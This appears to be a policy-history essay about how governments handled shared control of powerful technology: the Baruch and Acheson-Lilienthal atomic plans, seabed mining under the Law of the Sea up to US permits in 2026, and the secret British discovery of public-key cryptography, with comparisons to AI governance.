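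Britain thus had a veto over the weapon's use and a share of the science, but almost no claim to the profits. In September 1944 the two leaders also agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both chose to end it. That promise appears in a State Department history of the partnership, Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Most members of Congress did not know about either agreement.

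### Openness or custody

In June 1945 a committee at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the secretary of war against relying on secrecy. The *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, predicted that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts. Without effective international control, it warned, an arms race would begin as soon as the Americans revealed what they had. The argument relied on these predictions and did not require foreigners to deserve the knowledge.

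In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project while the war was still on and to start negotiating over control. He gave no details of how control would work. The two leaders rejected the idea and ordered inquiries into his activities. Bohr made his case publicly in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), arguing that "full mutual openness, only, can effectively promote confidence and guarantee common security". He reasoned that a country that hides nothing cannot prepare a surprise attack.

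The argument for openness depends mostly on its being mutual. If only one side opens up, the other learns its secrets and gives nothing back. In August 1945 the American government published a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project and firmly believed in secrecy, had supported publication because he thought it would mark the limit of what people could say in public. The Soviet Union already had its own bomb when Bohr wrote his letter, and the Korean War began 16 days later.

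Officials who favoured custody described it as a duty. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman told Americans that they must make themselves "trustees of this new force". Groves thought the United States should keep the bomb until somebody found an enforceable way to outlaw war, which he did not expect to happen. Custody also had a military purpose, because American troops were going home while Soviet troops remained in the middle of Europe, and the bomb compensated for the smaller American force. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, made giving up the bomb conditional on a guarantee of safety against atomic attack, against other illegal weapons and perhaps "against war itself".

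The value of custody depended on how long it could last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four years. Groves believed the Soviet Union lacked both the precision industry and the high-grade uranium, and as late as 1948 he compared the United States to an automobile and the Soviet Union to an oxcart. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

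### An owner for the world's uranium

The United States, Britain and Canada declared in November 1945 that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, and the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission the following January. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants to prepare an American position. David Lilienthal, who had run the government's power dams in Tennessee, led them. The others were three company executives and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

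The five began, as most people did, with the idea of banning atomic weapons and using inspectors to enforce the ban, but they gave this up after some weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve largely the same steps, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to detect a small amount of material going missing. A single diffusion plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, each as well informed as the people running it, and few able scientists would want the job. The inspectors would also have to question individual workers and keep track of scientists, and the five expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

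They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the dangerous parts of the industry. As *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* set it out, the Authority would work as follows:

1. It would search the world for uranium and thorium, own or lease every useful deposit, and do all the mining and refining.
2. It would own and run every plant that could make bomb material, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford.
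3. It would lease fuel to governments for research reactors, for making medical isotopes and, some years later, for power stations. Governments would need its licence to build them.
4. It would do its own research, even on explosives, so that it would be the first to know if some supposedly safe activity turned out to be dangerous.

The scheme was possible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so an organisation that controlled uranium would control every later step. The scheme also made cheating easier to recognise. Since only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to establish what its owners intended, as they would if nations were allowed to mine for peaceful purposes.

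A government could still send soldiers to seize the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants therefore wanted plants and stockpiles spread among countries, so that a seizure would warn the other countries and leave them with plants of their own. The plan protected those countries mostly by giving them time to respond before the seizing country had a bomb. Baruch later estimated that it might have one within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

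The consultants' weakest technical assumption was that the Authority could "denature" the leased fuel, making it useless for bombs by mixing in other forms of the same element. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible, though people believed it was at the time. Baruch was already cautioning in June 1946 that the public had overestimated denaturing. Without it, far fewer activities would have been safe enough to license, and the Authority would have had to run most power reactors itself or watch them closely.

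The plan came closer than any other official proposal of the period to a full global claim, one covering ownership and control as well as benefits. It was vague about benefits. The consultants asked how the Authority would compensate countries for their uranium and who would get the electricity from its reactors, but left both questions for later. They also did not settle when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee was willing to release some information at the start of negotiations, and estimated that this might save a well-equipped rival up to a year on a five-year programme.

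### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

Truman chose Baruch as his negotiator largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him, and gave him power to make policy. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His main addition was punishment for countries that broke the agreement. He told the United Nations in June 1946 that it must be "immediate, swift, and sure", and that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the system of control was working.

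Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy their existing bombs within three months of its taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees would handle compliance and the exchange of information under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

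Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, though it may have been the least important issue in dispute. Zaidi and Dafoe say it probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which countries could make without a vote. But the veto still mattered to the Soviet Union because without it decisions would be made by majority, and in 1946 most members of the United Nations sided with the United States.

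Both sides made some concessions in the autumn. A Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned his government that it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Using cables from Stalin's papers, the historian David Holloway showed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020) that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed permanent international inspection within the Security Council system in November, and Stalin approved. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority. American officials had offered to release information before any treaty took effect.

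On 30 December 1946, at Lake Success, New York, the commission adopted the Baruch plan by ten votes to none (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* (1947), Truman saw the result as proof that the plan was fair. Soviet officials could as easily have read it as a preview of how majority voting would go. The commission's report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. According to the US Energy Department's history (OSTI, *International Control*), the plan was dead by early 1947, although delegates kept debating it into 1948.

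### Secret from creation

While the United Nations was discussing how to share atomic knowledge, Congress made sharing it a crime in the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power. Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had thought of it. It stayed secret until the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death.

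The Act also gave the government ownership of all the country's bomb-grade material and barred patents on weapons. The American companies that had built the plants had no more claim to the material than foreigners did. Congress had adopted within the United States roughly what the consultants had proposed for the world, with a single public body owning whatever was dangerous.

Under the Act, no American could exchange information on industrial uses of atomic energy with another country, even a wartime partner, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. But the wartime partnership was failing before the Act passed. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers had signed a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation". According to Arneson, when Britain then asked for help with its own plutonium reactors, American officials did not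 want such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also feared that a new private agreement, which the United Nations Charter would oblige them to register, would damage the talks on international control.

Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, told Truman that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war for the sake of the joint project and was now entitled to information that would speed up its programme. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily over uranium, where they benefited, but reluctantly where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that he had understood the memorandum to cover basic science, not the design of plants. Attlee had the stronger argument, since Britain had signed away commercial advantage in 1943, not knowledge. But Britain needed the plans more than Truman needed Attlee's goodwill, and Truman refused. Washington refused Britain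 again in 2026, when it asked for an exemption from the American order on AI models.

Britain's one bargaining asset was uranium ore. Under an interim deal of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally, and British stocks grew while the Americans ran short. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, Britain got information in nine agreed areas, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, along with the British veto over the bomb's use. Arneson wrote that the Americans still shared less than Britain wanted, and blamed the 1946 Act.

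### What the monopoly bought

In January 1947 Attlee and a handful of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had told colleagues a few months earlier that Britain must have one with a Union Jack on top. He did not want any successor to be talked to as the American secretary of state had just talked to him. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not cause the British bomb, since Britain had announced its plutonium reactors before Congress passed it. But because of the Act, British scientists had to repeat work that some of them had already done in America. Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

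The Act came too late to keep the main secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to the American bomb laboratory with the British team, had passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. Supporters of custody could point out that Fuchs had joined the project through the partnership with Britain. But wartime secrecy at its strictest had not stopped him, and after 1946 the law excluded Britain, whose scientists already knew much of the design, even though the Soviet Union had the plans.

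The Soviet Union might well have succeeded without spies. Historians usually credit them with saving it a year or two, and it tested a better design of its own in 1951. If they are right, then without spies Bush and Conant's estimate would have been somewhat too short, and Groves's expectations would still have been badly wrong. The American monopoly lasted four years, and the United States had few bombs for most of that time. Zaidi and Dafoe give fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. By 1959 American and Soviet stocks had passed 10,000.

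### Sharing reactors instead

By 1953 the United States had less to protect through secrecy. That December President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the atomic powers hand some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would pass it on to countries for medicine, farming and electricity. The American programme that followed became known as "Atoms for Peace". Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 so that the government could make nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries and American companies could build reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in July 1957.

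The IAEA had much narrower powers than the Authority proposed in 1946. Nations kept their mines, plants and bombs. The agency promoted peaceful uses and at first inspected only material and projects that came through it or that governments chose to place under its supervision. Eisenhower's store of shared material stayed small because supplier countries preferred to deal with customers directly. Governments in the 1950s kept ownership and control for themselves and shared some of the access and gains.

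This was easier to agree on, but it carried the risk the consultants had described in 1946, that only its pledge would stop a country with a reactor from turning to weapons. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use the reactor for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

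Britain got its partnership back in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite the previous October, which made American officials more eager to pool efforts with their allies, and Britain had tested its first hydrogen bombs. In July Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing their own atomic weapons. Only Britain met the condition, and the two governments signed an agreement at once. France, which did not qualify, tested its first bomb in 1960.

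Britain gained access to American designs after showing that it could build nuclear weapons without them. This supports the idea that a leading country shares more readily when its lead has narrowed, because the secret is worth less and the partner has something to offer. Britain's success also gave other allies a reason to build bombs, since having one was the way to get American help.

### Why international ownership failed

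Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, blamed the order of steps in Baruch's plan, which put a survey of Soviet uranium early and the surrender of American bombs last. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Russians had two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the arrangement as a hidden American veto, because the United States could take the information and leave. This is one reason not to treat the Baruch Plan as an offer to give away a secure lead for little in return. Gromyko's order had the reverse fault, since it required the Americans to give up their bombs first.

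Flexibility about the order of the steps did not bring agreement, because the two sides differed on what control meant. The Western countries wanted an international body to own atomic plants, while the Soviet Union would accept only periodic inspection of plants that stayed in national hands. The consultants had said that much of the order was open to negotiation, and an American plan of December 1945 would have let one stage begin before the previous one ended. In 1948 the Soviet Union itself proposed that a ban on the bomb and a system of control take effect at the same time.

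That suggests inspection was the deeper problem. A system open enough to reassure the Americans would have sent foreign geologists and engineers all over the Soviet Union, where they would also have identified targets to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given one side enough information without seeming to threaten the other's existence. Later history lends this some support. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite without admitting inspectors. But by then both also had large arsenals, so satellites don't fully explain the agreement, and the treaty left every weapon in national ownership.

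The remaining explanation is that neither government wanted an agreement enough for any design to succeed. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's recollection calls for some caution because he had spent 1946 rejecting American proposals, but the Wilson Center documents are consistent with it. They show that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the wording of proposals, which does not mean that they expected or wanted a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Americans too were negotiating for propaganda. They think the failure had several causes and would have happened even without some of them.

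Mistrust is the best of the three explanations because, unlike problems of design, it accounts for the timing of Stalin's programme. Its weakness is that the way the powers handled the bomb was itself one cause of that mistrust. Churchill and Roosevelt had kept the project secret from Stalin, their ally, who was learning about it from spies. If they had followed Bohr's advice in 1944, Stalin would have learned little new about the project, but he would have known that they were willing to tell him about it. It is impossible to tell from a single case whether this would have changed anything. Zaidi and Dafoe think international control would have been likely only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 and a more accommodating successor had replaced him.

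### How far the comparison with AI goes

Writers on AI governance often return to this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Many critics say the two technologies differ too much for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that it can still be useful because it provides concepts and warnings of what will fail, and makes ambitious proposals respectable. This defence is a little too permissive, since it counts both similarities and differences as lessons. It is more informative to check whether AI has the features that made international ownership look workable in 1946.

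Atomic energy depended on uranium, a scarce material that everyone needed. Advanced AI chips are the obvious counterpart. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of the goods on the main international control list for nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield proposes offering access to chips as the reward for joining a set of new institutions, including a joint AI project of the United States and its allies. But programmers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer chips, whereas no reactor designer in 1946 could do without uranium. Belfield accepts that large gains of this kind would make the proposals much less compelling. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

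The 1946 plan also drew a clear line between what only the Authority could do and what anyone could do, so an unauthorised uranium mine would have been proof of a violation. The existence of a data centre doesn't prove a violation, because most data centres do ordinary work. An inspector would have to find out what the operators of a lawful building were doing inside it, a task the consultants thought hopeless. Governments have tried to draw a new line by setting a threshold for the computing used to train a model. The history of denaturing suggests some caution, because that boundary between safe and dangerous also rested on a technical belief, and the belief turned out to be wrong.

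Ownership has changed as well. Truman could offer Oak Ridge to an international body because his government owned it. Private companies build the leading AI models, so a president who wanted to make the same offer would first have to buy or take them. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the delegates of 1946 had all seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and that AI might cause no such visible disaster before governments have to decide how to control it.

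The comparison between atomic energy and AI works best for the politics between rivals. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They also concluded that an AI agreement that fixes one country's lead in place would look no fairer to its competitors. They contrast the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An equivalent moment may not come with AI. A country that can already retaliate after any attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

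## Seabed mining and the common heritage of mankind

The 1946 plan for international ownership of the world's uranium failed, but governments later agreed on something similar for deep-seabed minerals. No country could claim these minerals as its invention, but technology still mattered because only a few companies, nearly all from rich countries, had any prospect of mining them at depths of four or five kilometres. If the seabed belonged to whoever could mine it, those companies would take the best deposits.

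### Malta's proposal

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked a committee of the General Assembly to consider international control of the seabed beyond national waters. He spoke at length about manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal ore that lie loose on the ocean floor. His figures, in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), came from the American mining engineer John Mero. Mero estimated that the nodules of the Pacific alone held enough copper for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 40 years for known land reserves. He thought companies could mine and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100.

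Pardo expected countries with the technology to divide the seabed among themselves and use it for military purposes. He also warned that unrestricted mining would hold down metal prices and shrink the markets of countries that depended on exporting minerals mined on land. He said that national appropriation might be inevitable, but that governments should at least consider an alternative before appropriation became irreversible. An American congressman had asked who "put the Maltese Government up to" the proposal, and Pardo answered that nobody had.

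In December 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, the common heritage of mankind. The vote was 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, mostly from the Soviet bloc. The United States voted in favour, although its companies were among the leaders in ocean mining. President Nixon had proposed that May that countries give up their claims to the seabed beyond a depth of 200 metres and pay royalties to benefit poorer countries. This is some evidence that leading countries do not always refuse to share. But the United States expected something in return, because its navy wanted to limit coastal states' expanding claims to the sea.

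States also gave up little by endorsing the principle, since nobody was mining nodules. Mero's price estimates proved far too optimistic, and companies had still not begun commercial mining in 2026. Pardo's own speech had shown that the money was already in oil and gas. Coastal states meanwhile won exclusive rights to resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, which took most of the offshore oil, gas and fish out of any common pool.

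### How Part XI was supposed to work

Turning the declaration into a treaty took another 12 years. Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which it calls "the Area". Under the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, the ban on ownership that comes with common heritage applies to companies and individuals as well as states. All rights in the Area's resources belong to "mankind as a whole", and an International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. Every party to the Convention belongs to the Authority, which is based in Jamaica. The Convention also provided for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run.

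A private company that wanted to mine would have gone through the following steps:

1. It would find a member state to sponsor it and propose an area large enough for two mines. It would divide the area into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data.
2. The Authority would choose one part and reserve it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company would mine the other.
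3. The company would pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year until production began. After that it would pay either a charge on the value of its metal, at 5% for ten years and 12% from then on, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits.
4. If the Enterprise asked, the company would sell it the technology it was using in the Area, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms".

The company divided the area into two parts, and the Authority chose which one to keep. A company that put all the best nodules in one part would risk losing them, so it had a reason to divide the area fairly. The method also saved the Authority the cost of exploring.

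The payments would have done little for poor countries. A mine selling $500 million of metal a year would have paid $25 million annually in its first decade and $60 million later. Divided among the roughly 3.5 billion people in developing countries in the early 1980s, $60 million is less than two cents each a year. It would have taken dozens of mines for the money to matter much, but the Convention set a temporary ceiling on production, tied to growth in demand for nickel, to protect exporters on land. Developing countries had conflicting interests. Zambia and Zaire sold copper and cobalt and wanted less seabed mining, while countries with no such exports stood to gain from more.

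Under Article 5 of the Convention's third annex, the Enterprise could invoke the duty to sell technology only if it could not buy equally good technology on the open market at a reasonable price. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. A developing country that wanted to mine the reserved half of a company's area could also invoke it. A company could not use somebody else's equipment in the Area without the owner's written promise to sell to the Enterprise on the same basis.

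### The quarrel over compulsory sale

To the developing countries, the reserved sites were worthless without the sale of technology. A handful of consortia from North America, Western Europe and Japan had the equipment, and if they refused to sell it to a new competitor, the Enterprise would have the right to mine half of every area but no means of doing so. The developing countries also argued that the 1970 declaration had already ruled out mining by countries acting on their own, so the companies had no prior freedom to give up. Both arguments rested on the moral claim that everyone should benefit from resources that nobody made.

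President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign. His government objected to the following terms in particular:

- Private companies would have to sell technology to a competitor.
- Governments would have to provide interest-free loans for half the cost of the Enterprise's first mine and guarantee its borrowing for the other half. The United States would have been the largest contributor.
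- The production ceiling would keep metal off the market.
- The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's 36-member Council, while the Soviet bloc had three.
- A conference held 15 years after mining began could eventually change the rules for every party, including those that had voted against the change.

The objection to compulsory sale is strongest where technology consists of know-how, because a court can't return a trade secret to a company as it could a machine. An arbitrator might also set the price too low. Investors who expected this would spend less on developing the equipment. But the duty to sell was a last resort, and the seller would be paid. The loans seem more damaging, because companies would have had to compete with an Enterprise that borrowed on far better terms.

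Reagan was also rejecting a bargain that an earlier American government had helped design. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, had promoted the paired sites as a compromise between mining only by private companies and mining only by the Authority, and had offered financing and technology help to get the Enterprise started. Congress had prepared an alternative in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which let the government license American companies until a treaty came into force. Even that law put a small tax on seabed minerals to build a fund for sharing revenue with other countries under a future treaty.

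### What the 1994 agreement removed

By 1993 enough countries had ratified the Convention to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The new Authority would have no miners to license and few members able to fund it. Low metal prices made the Enterprise's prospects look poor, and after the collapse of the Soviet Union fewer governments believed in state-run mining. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a second treaty, which was officially an agreement to implement Part XI but in practice rewrote it.

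| | 1982 Convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mining technology | Companies must sell it on request | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the open market or get it through joint ventures |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Governments lend or guarantee the money | Governments owe nothing, and the Enterprise starts through joint ventures |
| Production | A temporary ceiling | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
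| Payments | Detailed rates in the treaty | The Authority sets rates similar to those for mines on land |
| Council decisions | Large majorities can outvote any group | Groups such as the main consumers of the metals can block a decision |
| Reserved sites | One of each pair | Unchanged, but the company that proposed the site gets the first offer of a joint venture there |
| Ownership | No state may own the Area | Unchanged |

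The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI of the Convention* ends compulsory technology transfer by stating that Annex III, article 5, "shall not apply". Companies can therefore refuse to sell their technology without breaking any rule. Governments promised instead to promote scientific cooperation and training, and to cooperate if the Authority asked for help in obtaining technology at a commercial price.

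These changes met nearly all of Reagan's objections. They also guaranteed the United States, as the largest economy, a seat on the Council if it joined. President Clinton's government signed the agreement at once, but the Senate has never voted on it or on the Convention, and the United States takes part in the Authority only as an observer. The developing countries had given up their means of using the technology themselves to bring in the countries that had it, but the United States, the most important of those countries, did not join.

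The 1994 agreement kept the rule against national ownership, the Authority's control over mining and the promise to share benefits. It also kept the reserved sites, although developing countries have not used them quite as their negotiators expected. Nauru and Tonga, Pacific states with no mining technology, sponsored exploration of reserved sites by firms that now belong to the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The governments were to receive fees, while the company got access to seabed that others had already surveyed and kept the technology. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause in the agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. The Authority missed the deadline and was still debating the rules in July 2026.

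### American permits since 2025

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 Act for American companies to mine beyond national waters. The White House's *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025) justifies this by the need for metals that no foreign adversary controls and by China's growing influence over seabed minerals. Trump also asked for a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible. The order is therefore a national claim to control and access, but it leaves open whether other countries should share the gains.

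Five days later The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit. Its plans included seabed that another subsidiary had been exploring under Nauru's sponsorship. Other companies followed. In June 2026 Deep Sea Minerals Corp. cleared an early stage of review by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency that decides on permits, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026). NOAA later certified The Metals Company's application to explore, the first such certification under Trump. Conservation groups sued in September over NOAA's failure to publish the relevant studies, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In early November The Metals Company expected a decision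 on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

Alberts (2026), in *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific’s high seas now rival the area*, found that in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific that most interests miners, companies held or had applied for US claims covering about half as much area as the Authority had designated for mining. Some of these claims overlap the Authority's contracts, some overlap sites it holds in reserve to benefit developing countries, and others overlap one another.

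The American government has also been leasing seabed in its own waters, where common heritage does not apply. *U.S. Holds Historic Deep-Sea Mining Lease Sale* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an auction off American Samoa in November 2026 drew high bids of $6 million for more than 31.5 million acres. The price, about 19 cents an acre, suggests that bidders still see mining there as a distant possibility. The obstacle in American waters is domestic law. *How the courts could still sink Trump’s deep-sea mining plans* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that on 30 November a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the Endangered Species Act in planning a similar sale near Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands.

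Foreign governments have objected to mining under American permits for different reasons. China, which holds more of the Authority's exploration contracts than any other country, said the order violated international law. China has an interest in the Authority because it protects those contracts, but China also wants mining to go ahead. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said in 2025 that "the deep sea is not for sale", and more than 40 governments, including those of Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, oppose mining in international waters until scientists know more about the damage, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). These governments also want the Authority to hold back the miners it has contracts with.

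### Can common heritage bind countries that stay outside?

A treaty normally binds only the countries that accept it. Carvalho (2025), the Authority's secretary-general, replied to Trump in *Statement on the US Executive Order* that the ban on mining outside the Authority's control binds every country, including those that never ratified the Convention. She argues that common heritage has become customary law, the unwritten rules that countries follow because they believe they must. The Convention's near-universal membership supports this. But custom does not usually bind a country that objected while the rule was forming and kept objecting. The United States can cite its 1980 law and Reagan's refusal as evidence that it objected, though critics can point to its vote in 1970 and its three decades as a cooperative observer.

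Russia made a narrower argument. Petrovich (2025), in *Russian Federation General Statement*, noted that the United States had signed the 1994 agreement, and that a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. This argument avoids the dispute over custom, but the American government could end the duty simply by sending a letter saying it will not join.

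Defenders of American permits say that the permits make no claim to territory. The 1980 Act disclaims sovereignty over the seabed and treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison is imperfect, because a mining permit reserves a marked area for one company for 20 years or more, and nodules take millions of years to grow, whereas fish move and reproduce. But the permit excludes only other Americans and the citizens of countries that agree to recognise it. A company with an American permit would have no legal protection against a Chinese ship that arrived at the same site with a contract from the Authority.

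The Convention's members can also make the minerals hard to sell, because they have a duty not to recognise rights over minerals taken from the Area outside the rules. The Maritime Executive's *ISA chief warns that unlicensed deep sea mining ores will be hard to sell* treats this as the practical risk for miners. The duty matters because miners also need processing plants, which may be in member countries. The Japanese firm Pacific Metals has smelted nodules for The Metals Company in trials, and Japan is a party to the Convention. Trump's order calls for processing plants in the United States, which would weaken this pressure.

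The history so far does not show whether such pressure works. American authorities issued exploration licences to four consortia in 1984, and none of them went on to mine. Uncertain legal title may have deterred investors, but so may low metal prices and the difficulty of the work.

The common heritage principle has been less successful on the Moon, where no institution administers it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 gives the Moon's resources the same status as those of the seabed and commits its parties to set up a regime for them once mining is about to become feasible. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left the agreement with 17 parties. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, accept that a country can extract resources in space without claiming territory, and about 60 countries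 had signed them by the start of 2026. *Beyond the Space Race* quotes Scott Pace, who ran the White House's space council in Trump's first term, as saying that space is not the "common heritage of mankind". Some countries, including Australia and the Netherlands, belong to both arrangements.

The United States has more to lose at sea than on the Moon, because it relies on other parts of the Law of the Sea Convention. Its navy invokes the rules on free passage, which the United States accepts as customary law although it has not ratified the Convention. American lawyers can argue that those rules are mostly older than the Convention, while the Authority is a new institution that countries must choose to join. That argument may be legally sound, but it may not persuade a coastal state that accepted free passage as part of a bargain that included the seabed.

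## Cryptography, from a British secret to the December 2026 announcement

Any number of people can make the same mathematical discovery, whereas only one ship can take a given nodule from the seabed. A government that keeps such a discovery secret often cannot tell whether it is protecting an advantage or hiding something its rivals already know. Governments have faced this problem in cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, since at least 1970.

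### How public-key encryption works

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which armies and embassies sent by courier. Public-key encryption removed that step. Each recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two prime numbers, and the recipient needs the primes to work out the private key. With the primes 3 and 11, a recipient could publish the numbers 33 and 3. To send the number 4, somebody cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The private number 7 works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anybody can split 33 into its primes, but real keys use products more than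 600 digits long. Banks, browsers and armies rely on methods of this kind, although nobody has proved that they can't be broken quickly.

### The same discovery in Britain and America

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he was looking for a cheaper way to supply the armed forces with keys. He came across a wartime American report describing a way to secure telephone calls, in which the recipient adds noise to the line and later subtracts it. Ellis realised that if the recipient took part in the scrambling, the two sides might not need to share a secret beforehand. By January 1970 he had shown that this was possible in principle, but he had no practical method.

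Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a practical method of public-key encryption in 1973. It took him about half an hour one evening at home, where security rules forbade him to write it down. His colleague Malcolm Williamson tried to find a flaw in it and instead discovered a second method, by which two people can agree on a secret number over an open line. GCHQ told only its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). It thought the computers of the day were too slow to make either method useful.

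Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption in November 1976, along with the method Williamson had found. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found RSA, of which Cocks's method was a special case. They knew nothing of the British work. GCHQ revealed it only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

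The secrecy gained Britain little. It kept the idea from the rest of the world for a few years, which would have helped British eavesdroppers only if foreign governments would otherwise have adopted it in that time. From 1977 on, GCHQ was mainly hiding that it had been first.

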